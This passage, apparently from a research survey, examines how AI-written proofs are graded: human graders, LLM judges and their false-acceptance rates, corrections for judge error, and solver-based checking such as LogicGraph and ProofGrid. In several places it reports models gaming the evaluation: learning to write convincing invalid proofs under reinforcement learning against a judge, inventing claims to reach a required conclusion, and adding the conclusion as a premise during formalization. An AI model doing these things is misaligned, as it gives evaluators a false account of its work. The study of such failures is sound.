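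In *LogicTree*, He and Roy (2025) read and checked the proofs that models wrote for 200 four-hop questions from PrOntoQA-OOD. They accepted a proof if every step on the path to the answer was valid, ignoring unrelated attempts. With an ordinary chain of thought, GPT-4o got 83.0% of the proofs right. Its score rose to 99.0% when a program called LogicTree organised the search, kept a record of everything derived, and asked the model only to choose relevant rules and facts, make single deductions and check the results. GPT-4o-mini improved from 55.0% to 87.5%. This supports the 2022 diagnosis that planning was the main weakness, since the same models did far better when the program handled it. But GPT-4o averaged 32 steps per question with LogicTree and about 4 without it, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

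Most work from 2026 goes back to grading final answers instead of proofs. *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* asks for a final truth value on PrOntoQA, as it does on ProofWriter. Huang and colleagues rebuilt the original question generator, which has only 17 concept names and can't make long proofs. Their version has 624 names and goes up to 64 hops. A separate solver confirms the label and depth of all 4,000 questions, but the models still answer only true or false.

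InstructGPT's main weakness was choosing between valid steps, and longer chains don't necessarily test that. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) isolated this choice by asking models only for the next step of a proof. It measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of rounds of exploration needed to tell which first step can reach the goal. A chain with no branches has a lookahead of 1, however long it is.

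When there were at least two possible first steps, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and o3 began to collapse at a lookahead between 10 and 64. It eventually fell to about chance, which is one half with two options and a quarter with four. Newer models may well handle longer lookaheads. PrOntoQA needs far less lookahead because its hierarchies are single chains, and the model mainly has to decide whether to keep moving up the chain or use a property of the current concept. Near-perfect scores on it are therefore weak evidence that a model can plan a proof with many long branches.

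## The Open Proof Corpus and later benchmarks: proofs graded by people and models

PrOntoQA's parser can check only sentences that resemble its own templates, so it cannot check most mathematical proofs. Benchmarks of ordinary written proofs can use much harder problems, but they need people, or language models that people have tested, to grade the proofs.

### Thirteen graders and 5,062 proofs

For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) collected 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. About 84% of the problems are at high-school level, and the rest are at undergraduate level. The 13 graders had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stages of their country's selection for it. They marked each proof correct or incorrect and gave a reason, but they could also abstain or flag a verdict as uncertain.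 Written guidelines specified which omissions to accept. The graders marked about 43% of the proofs correct.

After several hundred proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues also began showing the graders a list of possible faults written by o4-mini, one of the models under test. To check for bias, they compared how often o4-mini's verdicts matched the graders' before and after this change, and found no significant difference.

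Two people graded about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. If each grader errs independently at a rate *e*, two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − *e*)² + *e*²

This gives an error rate of about 5%. The true rate could be higher, because two graders who overlook the same gap will agree. Graders may also err mostly by passing invalid proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues report that most disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked a mistake. If all disagreements arose this way, the 90.4% agreement would mean that a grader passes roughly 9% of invalid proofs.

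### Right answers with invalid proofs

Dekoninck and colleagues took 112 problems from MathArena, a benchmark that scores final answers, kept only the solutions with the right answer, and had people grade the proofs. Requiring a valid proof as well as the right answer lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. The two models had similar final-answer accuracy, so scoring only final answers would have hidden this difference, as it did for PRover and ProofWriter.

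Of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, only 114 included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and 109 of those came from o3. Most invalid proofs graders see therefore look complete.

### How well models matched the graders

Dekoninck and colleagues also tested models as judges on 292 of the proofs. GPT-5 gave the same verdict as the human graders 89.3% of the time, or 90.8% with a majority vote over five attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 85.4% in a single attempt, Claude 4 Sonnet 70.6% and GPT-4.1 61.4%. Since 36% of these proofs were correct, a program that rejected everything would have scored 64%, more than GPT-4.1.

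They describe GPT-5 as on par with people, since two human graders agree 90.4% of the time. The comparison is fair, but it also shows the limits of the test, because if 5% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect judge would score only about 95%. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) conclude that the labels are too noisy to evaluate the strongest judges.

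Mahdavi and colleagues also found shortcuts in the data. Models often failed at geometry, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more correct proofs than the others, separated sections with three dashes. A rule based only on those dashes and the word "triangle" scored 65%, which is weak evidence of a problem because rejecting every proof scores just one point less. More worryingly, a small classifier using a numerical summary of each problem and proof scored 75.3%, about as good as Claude 4 Sonnet with five votes.

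Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 were each least accurate when judging their own proofs, and o3 judged only 76.9% of its own correctly. This is a reason not to have a model grade its own proofs.

### Harder tests of judges in 2026

Overall accuracy combines two kinds of mistake a judge can make, rejecting valid proofs and passing invalid ones. Two rates separate them. The first, *s*, is the share of valid proofs that the judge passes, and the second, *f*, is the share of invalid proofs that it passes, also called its false acceptance rate.

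*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both on 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems. Experts read every proof to the end and distinguished fatal errors from errors that a small correction would fix. The table gives percentages for five of the eleven models tested. The last column counts a rejection only if the judge's explanation also agreed with the experts' analysis.

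| Judge | Valid proofs passed (*s*) | Invalid proofs passed (*f*) | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 78.9 | 26.7 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 29.4 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 51.0 | 39.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 61.3 | 32.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 62.1 | 35.0 |

Claude Opus 4.8 passed almost all of the valid proofs but also most of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 caught more errors but rejected about a fifth of the valid proofs, nearly always because it treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a mistake. It also rejected many invalid proofs without correctly identifying the error, so judges too can reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

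These rates are probably worse than they would be on typical proofs, because Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which an automatic verifier gave inconsistent verdicts.

On olympiad-level proofs, *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* found a smaller spread between judges. Balanced accuracy, the average of *s* and 1 − *f*, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models scored lower mainly because they passed flawed proofs. In one case, gpt-oss-120b repeated a proof's faulty step and approved it. In another, it made up the missing justification and credited the proof with it. Smaller models were also less consistent when they judged the same proof three times.

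Model judges may do worse on proofs that people write. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), no model matched the expert's mark exactly on more than 38% of students' solutions, while human graders matched each other 82% of the time. The best model was off by two or more points on 26% of the solutions.

Experts don't always agree either. For graduate-level proofs in graph theory, *GTBench* (2026) reports agreement between pairs of experts of 0.48 to 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An LLM judge's agreement with two of the experts was between 0.48 and 0.64, so it sometimes agreed with an expert as much as another expert did.

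### Prompts, rubrics and voting rules

The wording of the prompt can matter more than the choice of model. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Mahdavi and colleagues found that a strict step-by-step prompt called GIMO lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by up to 27.3 points because it led the model to reject valid proofs. The same prompt greatly helped Qwen3-30B, which accepted nearly every proof when given a general prompt. Only 18% of the proofs it accepted with the general prompt were valid, compared with 58% with GIMO. However, GIMO also reduced the share of valid proofs that the model accepted from almost 100% to 87%.

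Combining prompts can make judges more reliable. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* used 12 calls with eight different prompts and accepted a proof if at least eight calls passed it. This improved the smaller models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 points.

Evidence is mixed on whether giving judges a rubric or reference solution helps. In Mahdavi and colleagues' test, a rubric raised the share of valid proofs among those Qwen3-30B accepted from 22.9% to only 24.5%. Dekoninck and colleagues found no significant effect from giving their judges official solutions, which changed accuracy by between −2.7 and +4.7 points.

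In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave every judge a reference solution. On 200 olympiad proofs, the open model gpt-oss-120b agreed with people's pass-or-fail decisions at least as well as Claude Opus 4.7, at about a hundredth of the cost. Grayzel suggests that the reference helps weaker judges with parts of the task they would otherwise struggle with.

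Grayzel also had three cheap judges grade 1,000 proofs, of which people had passed 34%. The results below follow from the published figures:

| Rule for passing a proof | Valid proofs passed (*s*) | Invalid proofs passed (*f*) | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two of three judges pass it | 91% | 16% | 42% |
| All three judges pass it | 78% | 7% | 31% |

The same proofs would therefore score 42% or 31% depending only on the voting rule.

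A judge's error rates also depend on the proofs it grades. By the same calculation, gpt-oss-120b passed about 18% of the invalid proofs in Grayzel's data, compared with 61% in Kong and colleagues' test, which had harder proofs and no reference solutions.

### How judge errors distort a score

If a share *p* of a model's proofs is valid, its measured score *m* is:

*m* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

If a judge passes 90% of valid proofs and 10% of invalid ones, a model that writes valid proofs 20% of the time scores 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%. A model that writes valid proofs 5% of the time scores 14%, nearly three times its true rate. The table compares this judge with three others, using the error rates that Kong and colleagues measured.

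| Judge | Score if 5% are valid | Score if 20% are valid | Score if 60% are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 90%, *f* = 10% | 14% | 26% | 58% |
| Kong and colleagues' trained verifier (*s* = 79.4%, *f* = 15.0%) | 18% | 28% | 54% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 29% | 37% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 64% | 69% | 83% |

When a model is weak or the problems are hard, most proofs are invalid, so false acceptances have the largest effect. Judge errors also shrink the measured differences between models. A true gap of 15 points becomes 12 points with the first judge and about 5 with Claude Opus 4.8.

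Repeated attempts make this worse. Some benchmarks count a problem as solved if the judge accepts any one of five proofs. If *f* is 10% and the errors are independent, a model that never writes a valid proof would get credit for about 41% of the problems (1 − 0.9⁵).

### Correcting for known error rates

If *s* and *f* are known, the formula can be rearranged to recover the true share:

*p* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

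For the judge in the first row, a score of 26% becomes (0.26 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 20%, and 14% becomes 5%. Epidemiologists have used this correction for imperfect diagnostic tests since 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for LLM judges, with *s* and *f* estimated from a sample whose correct verdicts are known.

Testing a judge on a small sample leaves its error rate uncertain. If a judge passes 5 of 50 invalid proofs, the rate at which it accepts invalid proofs could plausibly be from 3% to 22%. A model could then score 14% with that judge without writing any valid proofs.

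The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every model compared. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example with biology questions rather than proofs. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the same error rates widened that false gap to 33 points. The judge was much worse at telling right from wrong answers for Gemma (*s* − *f* = 0.09) than for Qwen (0.38), and dividing by *s* − *f* magnifies any mismatch. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the rates separately for each model and reporting how much they differ.

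Kong and colleagues' results show the same difficulty with proofs. In a test on 94 held-out examples, their trained verifier passed 15% of invalid proofs. The same verifier scored gpt-oss-120b at 2.2% on problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. The correction would turn that into an impossible score of about −20%. A judge that passes valid proofs more often than invalid ones can't give an expected score below its false acceptance rate *f*, so *f* must have been close to 2% or lower on these proofs. The held-out proofs were chosen to be hard to judge, and gpt-oss-120b's failures were presumably easier to spot.

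Training a model against the judge can also change *f*. Reinforcement learning that uses the judge's verdict as its reward gives an invalid proof that passes the same reward as a valid one. Suppose that 20% of a model's proofs are valid before and after training, but *f* rises from 10% to 30% because the model has learned to write more convincing invalid proofs. Its score rises from 26% to 42%. Correcting the new score with the old error rates gives 40%, so the share of valid proofs appears to have doubled when it hasn't changed.

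Mahdavi and colleagues' attempt to train a better judge suggests how this could happen. They used reinforcement learning on human verdicts to train Qwen3-30B, which became much better at judging proofs and more than doubled the share of proofs it accepted that were valid. But on a separate set of solutions with known final answers, the share of accepted solutions with the right answer rose only from 60.4% to 62.6%, which was within the noise. They suspect that the judge had mostly learned to recognise bad style, such as missing justifications. A model trained against that judge could learn to write in the style it accepts without getting the mathematics right.

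### Judging research-level theorems

*TCS-Bench* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 300 statements from recent papers in theoretical computer science. The model receives the definitions and some of the earlier results, and must write the proof. The judge makes four calls to Gemini 3.1 Flash, each with the published proof as a reference, and accepts the new proof if at least three calls pass it. GPT-5.6 Pro scored 68%, and a system that chose between proofs from two Gemini models scored 71%.

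This judge agreed with experts on more than 90 of 100 proofs, half of which were valid. Paparas and colleagues call these proofs held out in the paper's introduction, but in describing their method they say they used them to optimise the judge's prompt. The judge's accuracy on new proofs may therefore be lower.

They don't report *s* and *f* separately, and correcting the 68% requires both. Ten mistakes on the 100 proofs could all be false acceptances (*s* = 100%, *f* = 20%) or all false rejections (*s* = 80%, *f* = 0%). The corrected score would be 60% in the first case and 85% in the second.

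*TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 398 theorems from papers accepted at two 2026 conferences. It withholds the source paper's lemmas and, when the task includes designing an algorithm, the algorithm itself. Three GPT-5.5 calls judge each proof without a reference, and at least two must pass it for it to be accepted. The best model in the main comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol, got proofs accepted for 18.8% of the theorems in one run and 23.6% across five runs. These scores are far below those on *TCS-Bench*, but the tasks and the judges both differ, so the gap can't be attributed to either alone.

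The judge rejects most bad proofs from weaker systems. In the first run, it accepted only one of the 398 proofs that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote at high effort without feedback or revision, so *f* must have been far below 10% for those proofs. It may be higher for stronger models, whose mistakes could be harder to find.

Yang and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the same proofs again. The ranking of the eight models they rechecked stayed the same, and their five-run totals changed by between −6 and +2 theorems. Results for four ways of organising GPT-5.5's search for a proof were less stable:

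| Search method | Theorems accepted by GPT-5.5 | Theorems accepted by Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and revising a set of lemmas | 101 | 103 |
| Tree search | 96 | 84 |
| Splitting the theorem into lemmas once per attempt | 93 | 96 |
| Discussion without splitting | 84 | 72 |

Tree search fell from second place to third. One possible explanation is that GPT-5.5 criticised the proofs as they were being written and also judged the final versions, so the proofs that were kept were more likely to pass. But that doesn't explain why two methods gained theorems. A change of +2 in the totals could also come from many reversed verdicts that mostly cancel out.

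### What judges make possible, and what audits can repair

The best argument for having people or models judge proofs is that they can grade many proofs that can't be checked formally. Yang and colleagues' pipeline could produce plausible formal statements in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, for only 221 of the 398 theorems, and their baseline systems proved none of the 221 in Lean. A solver can reliably check small logic puzzles, and LogicGraph compares judges' verdicts with a solver's, but research proofs in ordinary prose usually have no such check.

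Judges have also improved. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on expert analyses and required eight separate passes to accept a proof. This cut its false acceptance rate from 48% to 15% on the held-out proofs, while the share of valid proofs it accepted rose from 76% to 79%. A judge with these error rates is still useful for finding large differences between models and choosing which proofs a person should read.

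A human audit can correct the score without assuming that old error rates still apply. People grade a random sample of the proofs that the judge accepted and another of those it rejected. If a share *a* of the accepted proofs and a share *r* of the rejected proofs turn out to be valid, then:

*p* = *ma* + (1 − *m*)*r*

For example, if the judge accepts 26% of a model's proofs, and people find that 69% of the accepted proofs and 2.7% of the rejected ones are valid, then about 20% of all the model's proofs are valid. Researchers need to audit each model separately and repeat the audit after any training against the judge.

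A check of the judge's grades also has to be large enough. In *TCSAlgBench*, one author checked ten accepted proofs and found all ten correct, but that result would still be plausible if a quarter of all accepted proofs were invalid. The check did not include rejected proofs, so it also can't show how many valid proofs the judge rejected.

Larger audits reduce sampling error but not the graders' mistakes. A second grader can catch an error the first missed, and clearer guidelines can settle some disputes about acceptable gaps. But if every grader misses the same error, they will accept the proof as valid, as happened with Kempe's flawed proof.

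## LogicGraph: translating free-text proofs for a theorem prover

*LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate each step of a written proof into logic, then uses Prover9, a theorem prover for first-order logic, to check whether the step follows. The language model can translate free text, whereas PrOntoQA's fixed grammar can parse only sentences like its own. Using Prover9 to check the steps avoids relying on an LLM judge, which can read any proof but makes logical mistakes. *LogicGraph* also measures how many different proofs a model can find for the same conclusion.

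### Counting proofs by the premises they need

A benchmark that stores only one proof per problem can mark other valid proofs as wrong. *P-FOLIO* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,430 human-written proofs for realistic logic puzzles. Annotators in a pilot sometimes proved the same conclusion in different ways, but proofs of six or more steps took about an hour each, so every problem got only one. GPT-4 then judged whether a model's proof followed a path similar to the stored one. A valid proof that took a different path counted as a miss, although a model could make several attempts.

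Wu and colleagues instead list all the proofs of each conclusion, and define a proof by the premises it needs. A minimal support is a set of premises *S* that proves the goal *G*, although no smaller part of *S* does:

*S* ⊢ *G*, and *S′* ⊬ *G* for every proper subset *S′* of *S*.

In their example, Emma can enter a vault by using a PIN, a fingerprint or a security escort. The seven premises might read like this:

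- P1: Emma entered the correct PIN.
- P2: Emma's fingerprint matches.
- P3: Emma has a security escort.
- P4: Anyone who enters the correct PIN has a confirmed identity.
- P5: Anyone whose fingerprint matches has a confirmed identity.
- P6: Anyone with a confirmed identity can enter the vault.
- P7: Anyone with a security escort can enter the vault.

The minimal supports are {P1, P4, P6}, {P2, P5, P6} and {P3, P7}. The set {P1, P3, P7} also proves that Emma can enter, but it isn't minimal because P1 is unnecessary. The set {P1, P5, P6} proves nothing about the vault, since P5 concerns fingerprints and P1 concerns a PIN.

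This definition ignores the order of the steps. One proof might start by deriving that Emma's identity is confirmed, and another by combining P4 and P6 into "anyone who enters the correct PIN can enter the vault". Both use P1, P4 and P6, so they count as one proof, and a model can't raise its score by rearranging a proof it has already given.

### Building a problem backwards

Finding every minimal support in a long text by hand would be slow and error-prone, so Wu and colleagues use a program to build them into the text. The program starts from the conclusion and picks one of seven argument forms, such as modus ponens. To make "q" provable, it creates the premises "p" and "if p then q", and can then make "p" provable in the same way. To add another proof, it returns to an intermediate conclusion and builds a second set of premises for it. To prevent accidental proofs, it gives new premises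 new symbols unless it shares them on purpose.

The language model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp gives the symbols meanings from a field such as insurance or clinical trials and writes the premises in English. Prover9 then checks every planted step, confirms that the goal is provable, and tests the premises for contradictions. The benchmark has 900 problems with 2 to 19 proofs each and an average depth of 6.01. A third of the problems have 2 to 4 proofs, a third have 5 to 7, and the rest have at least 8.

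None of the three Prover9 checks tests for unplanted proofs, so the completeness of the list depends on the new symbols. The list is complete in the one problem that Wu and colleagues print in full. That problem has 17 rules and 3 facts about a research team, and the goal is to prove that the team completes a study of wheat. The assumption that it doesn't contradicts the premises about fieldwork, the premises about ethics guidelines, and, in two ways, the premises about grants. These four minimal supports are exactly the planted ones.

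ProofWriter stores thousands of proofs for some questions, although Wu and colleagues mistakenly list it as having one per question in their comparison with earlier benchmarks. LogicGraph differs from ProofWriter in that the model must find every proof.

### From a written step to a verdict

The prompt asks for every distinct proof in numbered steps, each with a bracketed list of the facts, rules and earlier steps it uses. The evaluation then has four stages:

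1. A language model separates the response into individual proofs and spells out references such as "Steps 1–3".
2. For each step, a language model writes the assumptions and the conclusion in Prover9's notation. It has the formulas for the puzzle's facts and rules and for conclusions that have already passed.
3. Prover9 tests whether the assumptions entail the conclusion.
4. Prover9 tests whether the goal follows from only the premises that the proof used.

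One faulty proof about the wheat study has two steps:

1. The team does its fieldwork in spring or in summer (Rule 10).
2. So the team completes the study (Step 1 and Rule 11, which says that summer fieldwork leads to completion).

The second step leaves out the possibility of spring fieldwork. A correct proof also cites Rule 3 and Fact 1, which together cover spring. Prover9 receives only Step 1 and Rule 11, so it rejects the step. It would have accepted the step if it had been given the whole puzzle.

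These checks don't need a stored proof. The evaluation uses the planted list only to identify which of the possible proofs a model has found.

### Agreement with human experts

Wu and colleagues compared their method with LLM judges that also received reference answers. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that agreed with human experts.

| Evaluator | Reference given? | Steps | Whole proofs |
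|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as judge | Yes | 77.3 | 71.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking as judge | Yes | 87.2 | 83.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro as judge | Yes | 86.1 | 83.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash translating for Prover9 | No | 97.6 | 94.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp translating for Prover9 | No | 98.8 | 95.2 |

The two rows for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp are the most informative comparison because they use the same model. Agreement with the experts was 71.5% when the model judged the proofs itself and 95.2% when it only translated them and Prover9 checked the logic.

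The LLM judges accepted invalid steps and also rejected valid ones. One proof cited two conditions but not the rule that something is controlled when both hold. The judges accepted the step anyway, presumably because they filled in the rule themselves. In another case, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rejected a valid step that combined three premises at once. Prover9 gave the right verdict on both.

The evidence would be stronger with more detail about the expert grading. The experts were four graduate students who also co-wrote the paper. The paper doesn't report how many proofs they graded or how often they agreed with each other, and its results don't separate false acceptances from false rejections.

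### One valid proof or all of them

Wu and colleagues tested sixteen models, most of them from 2025, so newer models may well do better. The table shows seven of the sixteen, with scores in percent.

| Model | Problems with at least one valid proof | Valid share of proofs written | Share of all proofs found | Same, problems with 2–4 proofs | Same, problems with 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
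| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.1 | 90.1 | 59.6 | 70.0 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 91.2 | 76.9 | 45.8 | 59.4 | 32.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.8 | 73.4 | 51.1 | 60.6 | 39.5 |
| o3 | 58.3 | 50.8 | 17.9 | 28.3 | 10.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1 | 36.1 | 12.9 | 19.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.6 | 9.7 | 6.0 | 8.9 | 4.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12.2 | 10.0 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Gemini 3 Pro almost always found a valid proof but missed about 40% of the possible ones. Counting all the proofs also changes the ranking. Qwen3-235B Thinking solved more problems than Gemini 2.5 Pro but found a smaller share of the possible proofs.

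Wu and colleagues conclude that models tend to commit early to one route, but that doesn't describe Gemini 3 Pro well. On problems with at least 8 proofs, its 48.5% share means it found at least 3.9 proofs per problem on average, compared with at most 2.8 on problems with 2 to 4 proofs. It found more proofs when more existed, though not in proportion. The description fits o3 better, since o3 found only about 0.9 to 2.1 proofs per problem in the group with the most proofs.

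On the wheat problem, every model in the published comparison found a valid proof. Gemini 3 Pro found three of the four valid proofs, while o3 repeatedly produced the same one. Qwen3-235B wrote six proofs, two of them valid, and its Thinking version found all four.

This kind of score needs a complete list of proofs, which ordinary mathematics doesn't have. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) instead has gpt-oss-120b summarise the techniques in each correct solution and group similar solutions. It then measures how evenly a model's solutions are spread over the groups, using entropy:

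*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of the model's solutions in group *i*. Four solutions that use one technique score 0, and four split evenly between two techniques score 1. The score measures how varied a model's proofs are, but not how many possible proofs it missed. It also depends on how the language model groups the solutions.

### Invented claims and missing citations

Most errors were in the logic of the steps, not in the models' understanding of the text. Wu and colleagues report that when models can't find a route to the goal, they tend to invent an intermediate claim or jump straight to the conclusion. The paper calls these fabrications "result-oriented" because the model is given the conclusion it has to reach.

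Some of these errors may be less serious than invention. A step that leaves out a rule fails the check even if the puzzle contains the rule and the model used it without citing it. Retesting each rejected step with all the puzzle's premises would help separate these omissions from invented claims, which still wouldn't follow. The error categories come from a language model, so they deserve some caution. Its published explanation of the faulty wheat proof describes Step 1 as missing from the context, although Step 1 is the line just before.

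The low scores of GPT-5.1 and gpt-oss-120b are surprising, because the much smaller QwQ-32B solved 50.9% of the problems. Translation errors probably explain little of the gap. If the evaluator is also right on 95% of GPT-5.1's proofs, correcting its errors would raise the valid share from about 10% to at most about 15%. But the 95% is an average, and agreement could be lower for a model that writes in an unusual style.

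The required format could matter more. If a model reasons correctly but often leaves rules out of its bracketed lists, both Prover9 and a strict human grader would reject its proofs, so high agreement between them wouldn't reveal the problem. The wording of the puzzles may also matter. One rule in the wheat problem applies if denying an extension "does not cause the research team to submit an appeal". In the underlying formula, this condition means that the extension was denied and the team did not appeal, but most people would not read it that way.

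DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp wrote the English puzzles, translated the answers and scored highest among the general models, at 61.0%. It may simply be good at these problems, but repeating the evaluation with Gemini as the translator would show whether DeepSeek benefits from translating its own answers.

### FoVer: how translation depends on the text

Translation is easy in LogicGraph because the sentences come from formulas that the translator can look up. *FoVer* (Pei, Du and Jin, 2025) tests translation on a wider range of texts. A language model turns an argument into a short Python program for the solver Z3, which then checks whether the conclusion follows. The table gives GPT-4o's results in percent, with its accuracy without a solver in the last column.

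| Text | Translations that ran | Right, of those that ran | Right overall | Right without a solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (template English) | 97.0 | 98.5 | 95.5 | 43.5 |
| FOLIO (puzzles written by people) | 96.1 | 73.8 | 70.9 | 72.4 |
| Model reasoning on StrategyQA | 71.7 | 82.6 | 59.2 | 79.2 |
| Model reasoning on MuSiQue | 80.8 | 91.8 | 74.2 | 55.0 |

The solver was the same throughout, so the differences come mainly from the translation, information missing in the text and errors in the labels. GPT-4o translated ProofWriter's template sentences almost perfectly but did much worse on FOLIO, whose sentences are more varied. On StrategyQA, where questions are often ambiguous, using the solver lowered its accuracy by 20 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did far better on ProofWriter than on the other texts, with 94.0% right overall.

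In many failures, the program didn't run, often because the model had mixed up types of object, such as people and places. A benchmark can detect these failures and report them separately, but a program that runs and misstates the argument is harder to detect.

Among the programs that ran, every remaining error on ProofWriter was on a question labelled "unknown" for which Z3 found a definite answer. Pei and colleagues checked some similar cases by hand and judged Z3's answers correct. A likely cause is that Z3 uses more forms of inference than the program that labelled ProofWriter. For example, if anyone big is rough and Bob is not rough, Z3 can prove that Bob is not big. ProofWriter's program only applies rules forwards, so it would label the question "unknown".

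For the other three texts in the table, the translator could also add unstated common knowledge. Real arguments often leave out obvious premises, so this raised accuracy on StrategyQA from 67.8% to 82.6% among the programs that ran. Added premises can also make a bad argument valid. Pei and colleagues' program stops if the translator adds the conclusion itself, which never happened in their experiments. But it would not catch two added premises, such as "p" and "if p then q", that together guarantee the conclusion "q".

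### Translators that repair the step they should test

A translation error can make a good step fail. For example, in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026), the translator sometimes dropped a limit that an earlier step had established on a variable. For a proof benchmark, it is more serious if the translator corrects a bad step and the solver accepts the corrected version.

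LogicGraph's instructions leave some room for the translator to add a premise that the proof left out. They tell it to identify the premises "explicitly used" in the step, and then to include only the "needed" ones. In the published case, the step needed a rule that the proof didn't use, and the translator correctly omitted it. If the translator had added the rule, Prover9 would have accepted the step, as the LLM judges wrongly did.

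In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) measured how often translators do this. They took 12,784 valid steps from mathematical solutions, made an invalid version of each, and had eight models translate both into Lean. A prover then tried to prove or refute the translations. They counted each proved translation of an invalid step as a "silent correction".

One altered step included the equation 3ˣ = 5 and had 51 in place of the original's 45. The translator Kimina made *x* a whole number, although it had correctly allowed any real number when translating the original step. No whole number satisfies the equation, so the premises could not all be true, and the false conclusion followed from them. A consistency test would catch this particular mistake.

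All four models trained specifically for translation often made silent corrections. Goedel, the best of them at translating valid steps, was also the most prone to correcting invalid ones. Cornish and colleagues suggest that silent correction is a side effect of training models to produce provable statements. General-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did this much less often. That is mildly reassuring for LogicGraph, which uses a general-purpose model, but the test involved mathematical steps and a different formal language.

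A translator's low overall error rate can hide a much higher rate on incorrect proof steps. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) had experts compare students' proof steps with a teaching tool's Lean translations. The translation was unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%), which gives an overall error rate of only 3.5%. In 12 cases, a student's small mistake, such as leaving out a matrix transpose, stopped the Lean code from compiling. The system retried until the code compiled and fixed the mistake in the process, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning.

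LogicGraph's 98.8% agreement on steps could hide a similar imbalance. If 90% of the graded steps were valid and every disagreement was a false acceptance, the evaluator would have passed 12% of the invalid steps.

Comparing the translated premises with a fixed list can catch some of these errors. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026), models first translated a logic puzzle into Lean and then had to prove the result without changing the translation. GPT-5 added premises at the second stage in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues analysed, it added the conclusion itself as a premise. Comparing the two stages exposed these additions. But DeepSeek-R1's errors were mostly in the first translation, which had no earlier version to compare it with. In one problem, it translated a premise about winning at a place as one about winning at an event,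 which was the statement it had to prove.

LogicGraph could prevent much of this, because it already has a formula for every fact and rule, and the answers list their sources by label. An ordinary program could look up "Rule 11" and "Step 1" and pass exactly those formulas to Prover9. The language model would then translate only the conclusion of each step. It could no longer add a missing premise, but it could still mistranslate a false conclusion as a true one.

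## ProofGrid: proofs in a small formal language

LogicGraph has to translate each written step before a prover can check it, and the translation can go wrong. ProofGrid avoids this by having models write their proofs in a formal language, which is small enough to teach in the prompt. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2025) introduced the benchmark in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of Language Models With Formal Proofs* and tested 15 models on it. Their extended version, posted in April 2026, has 15 tasks and covers 24 models.

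### A proof that makes an assumption and drops it

Eight of the tasks use NDL, a language for natural deduction. In this style of proof, the writer can assume something temporarily, work out what follows, and then drop the assumption, which logicians call discharging it. NDL's formulas are built from letters and the symbols `~` (not), `&` (and), `|` (or), `==>` (if ... then) and `<==>` (if and only if). It has no symbols for "all" or "some".

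Suppose the premises are:

- premise-1: `(A ==> B)`
- premise-2: `(B ==> C)`
- premise-3: `(~C)`

The goal is to prove `(~A)`. An NDL proof, with line numbers added, could be:

```
1  assume A {
2    B BY mp on premise-1, A;
3    C BY mp on premise-2, B;
4    false BY absurd on C, premise-3
5  };
6  (~A) BY by-contradiction on (~A), (A ==> false)
```

The checker keeps a list of the formulas that a step may use. At the start, the list contains only the three premises.

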